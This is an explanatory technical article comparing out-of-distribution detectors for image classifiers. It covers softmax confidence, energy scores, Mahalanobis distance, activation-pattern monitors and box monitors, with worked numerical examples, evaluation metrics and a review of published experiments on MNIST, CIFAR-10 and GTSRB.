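# How Activation-Pattern and Box Monitors Compare with Softmax, Mahalanobis and Energy Detectors

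## What each detector computes and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising, while a machine-learning system runs, inputs that do not come from the same distribution as its training data. It matters most for classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 returns a digit even for a photograph of a shoe, because it has no output for "none of these". Engineers who want to use such a network in a car or an aircraft therefore often add a detector, a second program that runs alongside the network and accepts or flags each prediction.

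Machine-learning researchers usually build detectors that compute a number from the network's outputs or internal values, such as softmax confidence, energy or Mahalanobis distance, and flag the input when that number passes a threshold. Researchers in formal verification, the field that proves properties of programs, adapted a technique called abstraction, which replaces a complicated set of program states with a simpler set that covers it. Their abstraction monitors store a simplified set covering the internal values that the training data produced, and flag any input whose values fall outside it. An activation-pattern monitor records which neurons were on or off, and a box monitor records the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Every training input used to build the record falls inside it, but a novel input can too.

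### Features, logits and softmax

A classifier computes in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and passes it through an activation function, most often the ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The values in the layers between input and output are the network's hidden features. Detectors usually read them close to the output, on the assumption that inputs of the same class produce similar values there. Here, h(x) is the vector of features that an input x produces in the layer the detector reads.

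The final layer turns the features into one raw score per class, the logits z₁, z₂ and so on, and the largest logit decides the prediction. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ(x) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax divides the whole probability among the known classes, even when the input fits all of them badly. The exponential also magnifies small differences between logits, so a class whose logit is 5 higher than another's gets about 148 times the probability. Reading these outputs as real probabilities, as people tend to do, can therefore be misleading.

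Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network's largest softmax value tends to 1 as almost any input is multiplied by an ever larger factor. The network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The scaled input eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the factor. The proof requires the mild condition that no two classes share the same linear part. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum.

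Ordinary images can also cause overconfidence. In their 2023 tutorial, *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and ran it on 10,000 pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The classifier labelled around 4,000 of them as digits with a probability between 0.95 and 1.

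### Softmax confidence

The simplest detector scores each input by its largest softmax value, despite that value's overconfidence, and flags inputs that score below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used this method in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It needs data only to set the threshold.

Softmax confidence works better than the clothing example suggests, because detection depends on how inputs rank against each other, not on whether a confidence of 0.91 means a 91% chance of being right. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%. But real digits mostly scored higher, and a randomly chosen digit outscored a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collected such ranking figures from earlier papers,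 and nearly all of those for softmax were between about 78% and 99%.

### Energy

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If a three-class network returns the logits (6, 1, 0) for one input and (12, 7, 6) for another, both have a softmax confidence of about 0.991, because the second list is the first with 6 added to each logit. A softmax detector therefore gives both inputs the same score, although the second has far larger logits.

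The energy score keeps that information. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, defined it as

E(x) = −T · log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is a constant called the temperature, usually 1. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is about 6.01 for the first input and 12.01 for the second, so the energies are −6.01 and −12.01. High energy is the suspicious direction, and a detector with its threshold at −9 would flag the first input and accept the second. (The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) prints the same formula but gives the direction the wrong way round.)

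With T = 1, the logarithm of the softmax confidence equals the largest logit plus the energy. In the example, this sum is −0.01 in both cases (6 − 6.01 and 12 − 12.01). Familiar inputs tend to have a high largest logit and a low energy, which partly cancel when added, so Liu and colleagues regard softmax confidence as the poorer signal. For two real images, a familiar photograph and a house number from a street scene, they report softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 from the same network, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

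They also argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of the training data, but this is a tendency, not a guarantee. The usual training loss is computed from the softmax output, so adding the same constant to every logit of an input shifts the energy by that constant without changing the loss. Experiments are needed to determine whether familiar inputs end up with larger logits in a given network.

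### Mahalanobis distance

Instead of the outputs, a detector can look at the hidden features and measure how far they lie from those of the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud. To build the detector, they run the training data through the network, average the features of each class k to get a mean μₖ, and compute a single covariance matrix S for all classes from the deviations around those means. The covariance records how widely each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. For a new input the score is

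M(x) = maxₖ −(h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ)

which is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of the features' own spread. The detector flags x when M(x) falls below a threshold.

The covariance matrix helps the Mahalanobis detector catch unusual combinations of feature values. Suppose two features both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) are both 1.5 standard deviations from the mean in each feature, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are about 2.4 and 45, because the second point goes against the correlation. A Gaussian monitor, which checks separately whether each neuron stays within, say, three standard deviations of its class mean, accepts both points.

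Lee and colleagues added two refinements to the Mahalanobis detector. The first shifts the input slightly in the direction that raises its score before measuring it, which tends to raise the scores of familiar inputs more than those of novel ones. The second computes a score at every layer and combines the scores with weights fitted on validation samples. They tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, against images of house numbers from SVHN, with the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar photographs. Softmax confidence detected 32% of the house numbers, the plain Mahalanobis score 55%, the score with shifted inputs 92%, and the version with both refinements 96%.

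A "Mahalanobis" column in a results table can therefore refer to quite different detectors. The refined figures also need some caution, because *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a shared benchmark for OOD detectors, lists the method among earlier work that used test samples to help choose its settings.

### Activation-pattern monitors

An activation-pattern monitor throws away the size of each feature and keeps only whether the neuron was on. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, write 1 for a neuron whose value after the ReLU is above zero and 0 otherwise, so that a layer of 40 neurons gives a string of 40 bits. The monitor takes shape after training:

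1. Run all the training images through the finished network.
2. For each class, collect the bit strings of the images that belong to the class and that the network classified correctly.
3. Enlarge each collection with every string that differs from a stored one in at most γ positions.

The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two strings differ, and γ is the tolerance. If the only stored string is 001, a tolerance of 1 adds 101, 011 and 000. At runtime, the network predicts a class and the monitor computes the new input's bit string. The monitor flags the input if that string is missing from the predicted class's collection.

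With no tolerance (γ = 0), many ordinary inputs produce strings that never occurred in training, because forty neurons allow about a trillion strings and the 60,000 MNIST training images can produce at most 60,000 of them. With γ = 2, each stored string covers 821 strings. Cheng and colleagues found that the monitor flagged 7.66% of ordinary MNIST validation images at γ = 0, 2.01% at γ = 1 and 0.6% at γ = 2. As γ increased from 0 to 2, the share of flagged images that the network had misclassified rose from about 11% to 32%.

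Raising γ reduces the number of warnings, but the monitor also catches fewer errors. The network misclassified 1.19% of the images, and the published rates imply that the monitor flagged roughly 69% of those errors at γ = 0 but only 16% at γ = 2.

Storage also limits the method. Cheng and colleagues keep the strings in a binary decision diagram, a compressed graph whose lookup time is proportional to the number of neurons but which becomes impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, they monitor only the neurons that most influence the predicted class. In their traffic-sign experiment, they monitored the most influential quarter of an 84-neuron layer. Later implementations store the strings as plain arrays and compare them in parallel on graphics processors.

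### Box monitors

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) keeps the neuron values that the bit strings discard. Like the bit-string method, it collects the features of correctly classified training images, class by class. It then groups each class's feature vectors into clusters with k-means, which gathers nearby points around a chosen number of centres, and raises that number until another cluster brings little improvement. It draws the tightest box around each cluster by recording the lowest and highest value of every neuron, so a box over d neurons takes 2d numbers to store, however many training images are in the cluster.

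The monitor again starts from the class the network predicts. It accepts the input if the feature vector lies inside at least one of that class's boxes and rejects it otherwise. A monitor that covers several layers accepts the input only if it passes this test at every layer.

Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the construction with a toy network whose watched layer has two neurons. For one class, the training inputs produced the vectors (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). With a single cluster, the box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 on the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 on the second. A new input at (0.45, 0.55) falls outside the box and triggers a warning. An input at (0.31, 0.50) passes, although no training vector lies in that corner of the box, because a box monitor, like the Gaussian monitor, treats each neuron separately and does not track which values occurred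 together. Using more clusters makes the boxes smaller and reduces this empty space. An activation-pattern monitor would accept both inputs, and even (50, 90), because both neurons are on in each case, as they were in training.

Henzinger and colleagues also compute the factor by which a box would have to grow, keeping its centre, to contain a given point. This factor is the largest ratio, across all neurons, of the point's distance from the centre to half the box's width. For (0.45, 0.55) it is 0.07 / 0.03, or about 2.3. The factor turns the verdict into a graded score of how far outside the record an input lies. For activation patterns, the equivalent score is the smallest Hamming distance to a stored string, which is always a whole number.

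The two families overlap. Henzinger and colleagues point out that softmax confidence is a degenerate box monitor. It uses the output layer and gives each class one box, which runs from the threshold to 1 on that class's own output and has no limits on the other outputs.

### Kinds of novelty

An input can be unfamiliar in several ways, and a detector that detects one kind well may detect another poorly. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) separates new classes, noise, severe sensor failures, shifts in conditions and adversarial attacks. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024), which presents a tool for tuning and testing monitors, also distinguishes unknown objects in a familiar kind of image from entirely different kinds of image.

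| Kind of novelty | What is different | Examples from tests |
|---|---|---|
| New classes | An unknown object in a familiar kind of image | Japanese characters shown to a digit classifier |
| Unrelated images | Subject and appearance both | Photographs of animals and vehicles shown to a digit classifier |
| Sensor noise and corruption | The quality of the image | Random speckle, shifted pixels, an all-black frame |
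| Changed conditions | Light, weather or setting around a known object | Blur, raised brightness, digits on house fronts instead of paper |
| Adversarial inputs | Small pixel changes computed to cause an error | Attacks such as FGSM, which follow the network's own gradients |

Researchers disagree about which inputs a detector should flag. Suppose a network trained to recognize dogs is given a blurred photograph of one. Azeem and colleagues count blur as a kind of novelty, so the detector should flag the photograph. Zhang and colleagues treat the photograph as in-distribution because its correct label is still a known class, so flagging it is a mistake. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) say the detector should flag the photograph if the network misclassifies it and accept it otherwise. If the network classifies the photograph correctly, flagging it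 is therefore a success under the first rule and a false alarm under the other two.

Novel inputs are also divided into near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training classes, and far-OOD inputs, which clearly do not. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues put other everyday objects in the near group and digits, textures and landscapes in the far group. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the meaning of the labels is not enough to separate the groups, so they sort the test sets by how hard they are to detect. This puts iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, in their far group, while the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists it as near, so "near-OOD" averages from different papers may not cover the same images.

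### False alarms, misses, AUROC and FPR95

A detector makes a false alarm when it flags an input it should accept, and a miss when it accepts an input it should flag. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

Suppose a detector gives each input a suspicion score, and a test contains 20 familiar and 20 novel images. Of the familiar ones, eighteen score 2, one scores 4 and one scores 6. Of the novel ones, one scores 1, seven score 3 and twelve score 5. Each possible threshold gives a different pair of rates:

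| Flag scores of at least | False alarms among 20 familiar | Detected among 20 novel |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 (5%) | 0 (0%) |
| 5 | 1 (5%) | 12 (60%) |
| 4 | 2 (10%) | 12 (60%) |
| 3 | 2 (10%) | 19 (95%) |
| 2 | 20 (100%) | 19 (95%) |
| 1 | 20 (100%) | 20 (100%) |

The receiver operating characteristic curve plots detections against false alarms for all thresholds, and the AUROC is the area under it. The AUROC equals the chance that a random novel input gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. Here the novel image scores higher in 354 of the 400 pairs, so the AUROC is 88.5%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

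FPR95 describes one point on the curve, but the literature uses the name for two different points, so the same detector can have two FPR95 values. One is the share of novel inputs that pass when the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs pass. In the example, that threshold flags scores of 5 and above, and FPR95 is 40%. The other is the share of familiar inputs the detector flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of novel inputs. In the example, that threshold flags scores of 3 and above, and FPR95 is 10%.

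The term "false positive rate" is confusing because some papers count familiar inputs as positive and others count novel ones. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both conventions in use and some papers that state neither. Even a stated convention can mislead. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, calls novel inputs positive but sets the threshold at 95% of the familiar ones. The choice of convention does not affect the AUROC, because swapping the labels and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged.

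AUROC and FPR95 can rank detectors differently. When Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on images of house numbers, energy missed 35.6% of the novel images at the threshold that passed 95% of the familiar ones, while softmax confidence missed 48.5%. But softmax had a slightly higher AUROC, 91.9% against 91.0%, because energy did better near that threshold, which an operator might choose, and worse elsewhere on the curve.

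A detector with a respectable AUROC can also perform poorly in use. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues took ODIN, a refinement of softmax confidence, and set a single threshold that flagged 5% of familiar CIFAR-10 images. At that threshold, ODIN missed 4% of the novel images from one test set and 51% of those from another, where its AUROC was still 90%. If one input in a thousand is novel, a detector with 10% false alarms and 95% detection raises about a hundred false alarms for every true one. AUROC and FPR95 don't reflect this problem because neither depends on how common novel inputs are.

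A monitor that only accepts or rejects has one false-alarm rate and one detection rate, so it supplies a single row of the table above and one point on the plot instead of a curve. The area under the lines joining that point to the two corners of the plot is not comparable with a true AUROC. For the row with 10% false alarms and 95% detection, this area is 92.5%, although the scoring detector that includes the same row has an AUROC of only 88.5%. A fairer test sets the scoring detector's threshold so that it raises as many false alarms as the yes/no monitor, and then compares their misses.

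Azeem and colleagues left the box monitor out of their AUROC table because it has no single threshold to vary in their tool. The enlargement factor of Henzinger and colleagues would provide one, and increasing it from small boxes to large ones would trace a full ROC curve.

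## What the mathematics guarantees and predicts

Henzinger and colleagues state two propositions about their box monitor. Both concern false alarms, and neither limits how many novel inputs the monitor misses.

### The two propositions

The monitor always accepts the network's prediction for an input that was used to build the monitor (Proposition 1). This is because each box contains every vector in its cluster, and a trained network produces the same class and the same vector whenever it is given the same image. The guarantee doesn't cover training images that the network misclassified, because they aren't used to build the monitor.

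A Gaussian monitor has no such guarantee, because its ranges can exclude some of the training values. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues treat this as the main conceptual difference between the two, since a box monitor must enclose every training value but assumes nothing about their distribution.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) extends the guarantee to inputs that resemble the training data. For each training input, the method computes an interval that contains every value a neuron could take if the input, or an early layer's output, changed by up to a chosen amount. It then widens the neuron's recorded range to cover that interval. The monitor therefore never raises an alarm for a change within that limit, but the wider ranges can let more novel inputs go undetected.

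Proposition 2 covers new inputs and requires the boxes to have converged, meaning that no further input from a known class would enlarge them. If the network correctly classifies a new image, adding that image to the record would not enlarge the boxes, so its vector must already lie inside one of them, and the monitor accepts it. So if a converged monitor rejects an input, the network has predicted the wrong class.

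Henzinger and colleagues call such alarms genuine, but a genuine alarm doesn't always mean that the input is novel. A handwritten 4 that the network reads as a 9 can also trigger one. No finite sample can confirm convergence, because the next familiar image might still exceed a recorded limit. In their experiments, they could only simulate convergence by adding the known classes' test images to the record.

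### Why neither proposition limits misses

A monitor whose boxes covered every possible value would satisfy both propositions and detect nothing. More training data can only enlarge the ranges of a fixed set of boxes, which reduces false alarms but makes novel inputs more likely to fall inside the boxes and go undetected. A single unusual training image can permanently widen a range.

Boxes can also contain a lot of empty space. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, measure how much of this space clustering removes. They draw one box around all the vectors, divide it into equal cells, and count the cells that the smaller cluster boxes touch. In their example with five vectors and two clusters, the cluster boxes touch 7 of 25 cells.

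A box over d neurons has 2ᵈ corners, one for each combination of low and high limits. With 40 neurons that is about 1.1 trillion corners, so 60,000 training images leave nearly all of them empty. In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) took 1,000 empty corners from a digit classifier's box, sampled ten points in each, and ran the points through the rest of the network. Many received high softmax confidence, so a softmax detector running alongside the box monitor would also accept many of them.

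Retraining the later layers to give every digit a probability of about 0.1 at these points removed the overconfidence and barely changed test accuracy, which went from 98.8% to 98.84%. But the points were feature vectors, not images. When Cheng and colleagues searched for small image changes that would reach a chosen corner, they sometimes succeeded but had difficulty when the corner region was small. Empty space causes misses only if real novel inputs land there, and geometry alone can't determine how often they do.

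If a novel image produces the same feature vector as a familiar one, no detector that reads only those features can separate them, whatever the shape of the stored set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) calls such errors irreducible, because these detectors test whether an input produces unusual features, not whether it comes from a different distribution.

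Softmax and energy detectors also miss any change in the features that leaves the logits the same, because they use only the logits. The last layer computes the logits by multiplying the features by a matrix of weights and adding constants. With 512 features and ten classes, the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. *CORE* (2026) describes this as a fundamental limit of detectors based on logits. Box and Mahalanobis detectors use the features themselves, so they can respond to changes in those directions.

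### A softmax threshold as a box

A softmax detector is equivalent to a box monitor on the output layer, so we can apply the same reasoning to it. Its box runs from the threshold α to 1 on the predicted class's probability, but the engineer chooses α instead of computing it from the training data. Proposition 1 therefore doesn't automatically apply. For example, if α is 0.9, a correctly classified training image with a confidence of 0.85 falls outside the box.

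Setting α to the lowest confidence among the correctly classified training images would restore the guarantee. Energy and Mahalanobis detectors can get the same guarantee if their thresholds are set at the most anomalous training score. Any of these detectors can therefore accept every training input if its threshold is loose enough, but it may then miss most novel inputs.

### A box and an ellipse around the same four vectors

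The four training vectors from Henzinger and colleagues' toy network, (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48), also show how the shape of the accepted region matters.

A Mahalanobis detector needs their mean and covariance. The mean is (0.40, 0.48). Dividing the summed squares and products by 4 gives variances of 0.0062 and 0.00045 and a covariance of 0.0006. For a point that differs from the mean by a on the first neuron and b on the second, the squared distance is

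D² = (0.00045a² − 0.0012ab + 0.0062b²) / 0.00000243

The training vector (0.40, 0.48) lies exactly at the mean, and the other three all have a squared distance of 2.67. A threshold of 2.67 therefore accepts all four, as the box does, and its boundary is an ellipse through the three outer vectors. The ellipse and the box have almost the same area, 0.0131 and 0.0132, but they accept different points:

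| Point | Box | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.455) | Accepts | 5.2 | Flags |
| (0.40, 0.512) | Flags | 2.6 | Accepts |

The first point combines a high value on one neuron with a low value on the other, although the two tend to rise together in the training data. The box doesn't detect this mismatch because it checks each neuron separately. The second point falls outside the box because its value on the second neuron is above the highest recorded value, though by only 0.002.

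The example uses the covariance of one class, whereas the method of Lee and colleagues shares a single covariance across all classes. The toy network's second class has five vectors, which vary less on the first neuron and more on the second. Pooling the two classes changes the squared distances of the points in the table to about 5.17 and 0.93, and the largest training distance becomes 5.04. The ellipse now barely excludes the first point, and the second lies well inside it. A shared covariance can make the detector accept too wide a range of vectors for one class when another class varies more.

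The two detectors can disagree much more when a layer has many neurons. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons with independent Gaussian activations, and the monitor was built from 5,000 training images. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a familiar input averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. The box typically extends about 3.7 standard deviations on either side of each neuron's mean.

If one neuron is five standard deviations from its mean and the rest behave normally, the squared distance rises by only about 24. The box monitor flags this input, but the Mahalanobis score barely changes. If instead every neuron is 1.2 standard deviations from its mean, the squared distance is 737, seven standard deviations above its usual value. The Mahalanobis detector flags this input, but the box monitor accepts it because every neuron's value is well inside the box.

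### The false-alarm rate of one box

Box monitors produce false alarms until they converge, and a simple model predicts how many. The prediction is illustrative because the model assumes that neurons are independent and have continuous values.

Take one neuron, n training images and one new image from the same distribution. Each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one exceeds the recorded maximum with probability 1/(n + 1). It falls below the recorded minimum with the same probability. The chance that it stays within the range is therefore 1 − 2/(n + 1). The monitor accepts the image only if all d neurons stay within their ranges, and for independent neurons the probabilities multiply:

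false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − 2/(n + 1))ᵈ

The table applies the formula to three cases. The first is roughly the size of the MNIST experiments, with 40 neurons and about 6,000 training images per class. The other two match ResNet-18, a common image network with 512 features before its output layer, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

| Training images in the box | Neurons | False alarms | False alarms if every lower limit is 0 |
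|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 40 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 5,000 | 512 | 19% | 10% |
| 500 | 512 | 87% | 64% |

The last column allows for ReLU zeros. If a neuron was off for at least one training image, its lower limit is 0 and no new value can fall below it. Such a neuron can trigger an alarm only by exceeding its upper limit, which roughly halves the alarm rate when that rate is small.

Correlation usually lowers the rate as well, because correlated neurons tend to leave their ranges on the same images. If all 512 neurons carried the same information, the rate with 5,000 images would be 2/5,001, or 0.04%. No form of dependence can raise the average rate above 2d/(n + 1), the sum of the individual neurons' chances of leaving their ranges. With 5,000 images this upper bound is 20.5%, close to the result for independent neurons. With 500 images it exceeds 100%, so it doesn't limit the rate.

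These figures are averages over many possible training sets, and a particular monitor could do worse. *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (Calafiore, 2026) bounds that risk for rules whose boundary depends on a limited number of samples. At most 2d training images set the limits of a box over d neurons, one for each minimum and maximum. With 512 neurons and 5,000 images, the bound implies a false-alarm rate below about 22% for 99% of training sets, without assuming independence.

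Real false-alarm rates may be higher than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that the images used to build the box are interchangeable with new images, but engineers typically build the monitor from the same images that trained the network. The network has fitted those images, so their features may vary less than those of new images from the same classes.

Clustering makes the problem worse because each box contains fewer images. If 5,000 images fall into ten equal, well-separated clusters, each box has 500, and the predicted share of familiar images rejected rises from 19% to 87%, though overlap between the boxes would reduce it. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) uses about as many clusters as the square root of the number of images in a class, or 70 boxes of roughly 71 images for a class of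 5,000. With 512 neurons, a familiar image would on average fall outside 14 of its box's ranges. Rejecting every image that falls outside even one would therefore be impractical, so the paper uses a graded score instead.

Detectors that threshold a single score avoid this growth with the number of neurons. Suppose an engineer scores 1,000 familiar images not used in training and sets the threshold at the 50th most suspicious score. Calafiore gives the exact distribution of the resulting false-alarm rate. The rate averages 5.0% across such samples, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, however many neurons the score summarises. The engineer can calibrate a box monitor in the same way if it has an adjustable enlargement factor, but not if its boxes are fixed.

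### What each detector should catch or miss

The definitions lead to different predictions depending on how the features change. The table assumes thresholds that accept most familiar inputs, an activation-pattern monitor with a small tolerance, and boxes built from unscaled features.

| Change in the features | Should be flagged by | Should be missed by |
|---|---|---|
| A few neurons far above their recorded range | Box | Activation pattern; Mahalanobis if the excess is small compared with normal variation across the layer |
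| Many neurons slightly off, all still on or off as usual | Mahalanobis | Box, activation pattern |
| Normal values in an unusual combination | Mahalanobis; activation pattern if the on/off combination is new | Box, unless clustering separates the values |
| All features much larger, in the same proportions | Box, Mahalanobis | Softmax, energy, activation pattern |
| Almost no neurons active | Softmax, energy, activation pattern | Box, if its lower limits are 0 |
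| Unusual features that leave the logits unchanged | Mahalanobis or box, depending on the change | Softmax, energy |
| The same features as a familiar input | None | All |

Implementation details can reverse some of these predictions. For example, Yahiaoui and colleagues divide most of their features by the length of the feature vector before building boxes. The monitor then responds mainly to the proportions between features, so it should no longer flag an input just because all its features are larger.

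To link the table to kinds of novelty, we have to guess how each kind changes the features. Severe noise and sensor failures seem the most likely to push neuron values outside their recorded ranges, so box monitors should do best on those. New classes that resemble the known ones should be harder for box monitors to detect, because they tend to produce ordinary values on each neuron. Mahalanobis detectors should have the advantage when the combination of values is unusual, and softmax and energy detectors when no class scores clearly higher than the others. Fixed boxes should raise more false alarms on wide layers and on datasets with few images per class.

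## Tests with withheld classes by the monitors' authors

An experimenter can test whether a detector recognises new classes by hiding some of a dataset's classes from the network during training. For example, the experimenter trains a classifier on the digits 0 to 5, builds the monitor from the same training images, and runs both on test images of all ten digits. The network has no output for the digits 6 to 9, so the monitor should flag every image of them. More generally, the experimenter can train the network on k of the dataset's n classes and vary k to see whether detection depends on the number of training classes.

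Images of the withheld classes have the same format and preparation as images of the known classes, so a detector can't succeed just by reacting to a different style of picture. However, the share of novel images changes with k. The MNIST test set has about 1,000 images of each digit, so about 80% of it is novel to a network trained on two digits and about 10% to a network trained on nine.

Henzinger and colleagues tested their box monitor with withheld classes, and the designers of two later monitors adopted this design. The designers of the 2018 activation-pattern monitor and the 2021 resolution-box monitor used different tests on some of the same datasets.

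### Activation patterns on stop signs

Cheng and colleagues tested their activation-pattern monitor on ordinary validation images, without withholding any classes. They counted how many of the flagged images the network had misclassified, because they assumed that an unfamiliar pattern indicates an unreliable prediction. On MNIST, raising the tolerance γ made flagged images more likely to be misclassified, but the monitor then missed most of the network's errors.

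Cheng and colleagues' other public dataset was GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 classes. The network misclassified 3.27% of the validation images. They built a monitor only for the stop sign, and it tracked 21 of the 84 neurons in the last hidden layer. The last column below is reconstructed from the published percentages, which fit a sample of 240 images but would also fit a larger sample with the same proportions.

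| Tolerance γ | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that the network got wrong | Counts if there were 240 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 8 errors among 79 flagged |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | 7 errors among 36 flagged |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 7 errors among 17 flagged |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 6 errors among 11 flagged |

By these counts, raising γ from 0 to 3 cut the false alarms from 71 to 5 and lost only two of the eight detected errors, a much better trade-off than on MNIST. But the final figure of 54.54% would then depend on eleven images, so one more or one fewer error among them would change it by nine percentage points. Cheng and colleagues also recommend choosing γ on validation images, and their published rates come from validation images too, so the rates at the best γ are probably somewhat optimistic.

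The experiment does not compare the monitor with another detector. Misclassified images also tend to have low softmax confidence, so a softmax threshold might have found the same errors. The results therefore show that errors are more common when activation patterns are unfamiliar, but not that recording patterns works better than using the network's output.

### Box monitors on four datasets

Henzinger and colleagues tested the box monitor on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. For each dataset, they trained one network on the first two classes, another on the first three, and so on up to all but one. For GTSRB they report results only up to 20 known classes. In further experiments, they found no significant link between the order of the classes and the monitor's performance.

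Henzinger and colleagues reused the two small architectures of Cheng and colleagues, one for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and one for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The table combines the accuracies and times from Henzinger and colleagues' paper with the layer sizes from their slides. The times were measured on a four-core laptop and are averages over all values of k.

| Dataset | Network's test accuracy | Layers watched | Clustering | Building the boxes | Checking all test images |
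|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | Last four (283 neurons) | 158.8 s | 7.6 s | 2.1 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91–99% | Last five (602 neurons) | 198.1 s | 14.3 s | 4.4 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 71–95% | Last four (826 neurons) | 168.1 s | 15.2 s | 5.6 s |
| GTSRB | 88–97% | Last hidden layer (84 neurons) | 6.1 s | 1.32 s | 9.2 s |

All four monitors take less than a millisecond per image.

Henzinger and colleagues mainly compared their monitor with softmax confidence, using thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99. The winning class's probability is at least 0.5 with two known classes but can be as low as about 0.11 with nine, so they placed the threshold 90% or 99% of the way from that minimum to 1. The 0.9 threshold became 0.95 for two classes and about 0.91 for nine.

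Softmax still performed poorly when the network was trained on few classes. To illustrate the cause, Henzinger and colleagues plotted the outputs of a Fashion-MNIST network with three known classes and one unknown class. Each output consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with uncertain predictions near the middle. Most outputs, including those for the unknown class, were at the corners or along the edges. The network therefore often assigned nearly all the probability to one known class when the garment belonged to the unknown class, and only a very high threshold could detect such inputs.

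Henzinger and colleagues show their main results as bar charts, with each bar measured as a percentage of the whole test set. A detector that misses 30% of the novel images therefore has a "missed" bar of 24% when the network was trained on two digits, but only 3% when it was trained on nine. Detectors can still be compared with each other when the number of training digits is the same, because every detector receives the same images.

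Henzinger and colleagues count a warning as correct whenever the network's prediction is wrong, so the successes in the charts include flagged images of known classes that the network misclassified, as well as novel images. This makes little difference on MNIST, because a network with 99% accuracy on nine known digits misclassifies about 90 images of them, compared with about 1,000 novel images.

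If the lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy, 71%, belongs to the network with nine known classes, that network misclassifies about 2,610 of the 9,000 known test images. Only 1,000 test images are novel, so about 72% of the inputs that the monitor should flag would be ordinary classifier errors. A detector could then score well by flagging ambiguous images of cats and dogs while missing most of the new class.

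In one version of the experiment, Henzinger and colleagues simulated convergence by adding the known classes' test images to the record. The false alarms disappeared, but the first proposition guarantees this for images already in the record, so the result doesn't show how often the monitor would raise false alarms on new images of those classes.

Enlarging the boxes to cover the test images often barely reduced the number of correct warnings. The boxes could therefore usually expand to include the familiar images that had caused false alarms without also including many novel ones. This suggests that more training data could reduce false alarms without causing the monitor to miss many more novel images, at least on these datasets.

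The traffic-sign dataset GTSRB has fewer than 1,000 training images for most classes, and Henzinger and colleagues found that the boxes did not converge sufficiently. This is consistent with the formula in the previous section, which predicts that a single box would reject about 17% of familiar images with 84 independent neurons and the dataset's average of 912 images per class. To compensate, Henzinger and colleagues used fewer clusters and enlarged every box by 10%.

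They therefore adjusted the box monitor to the dataset, while the softmax thresholds stayed at 0.9 and 0.99. A fairer test would have set the softmax threshold to produce as many false alarms as the boxes did. Otherwise, a detector can give more correct warnings simply because it gives more warnings overall.

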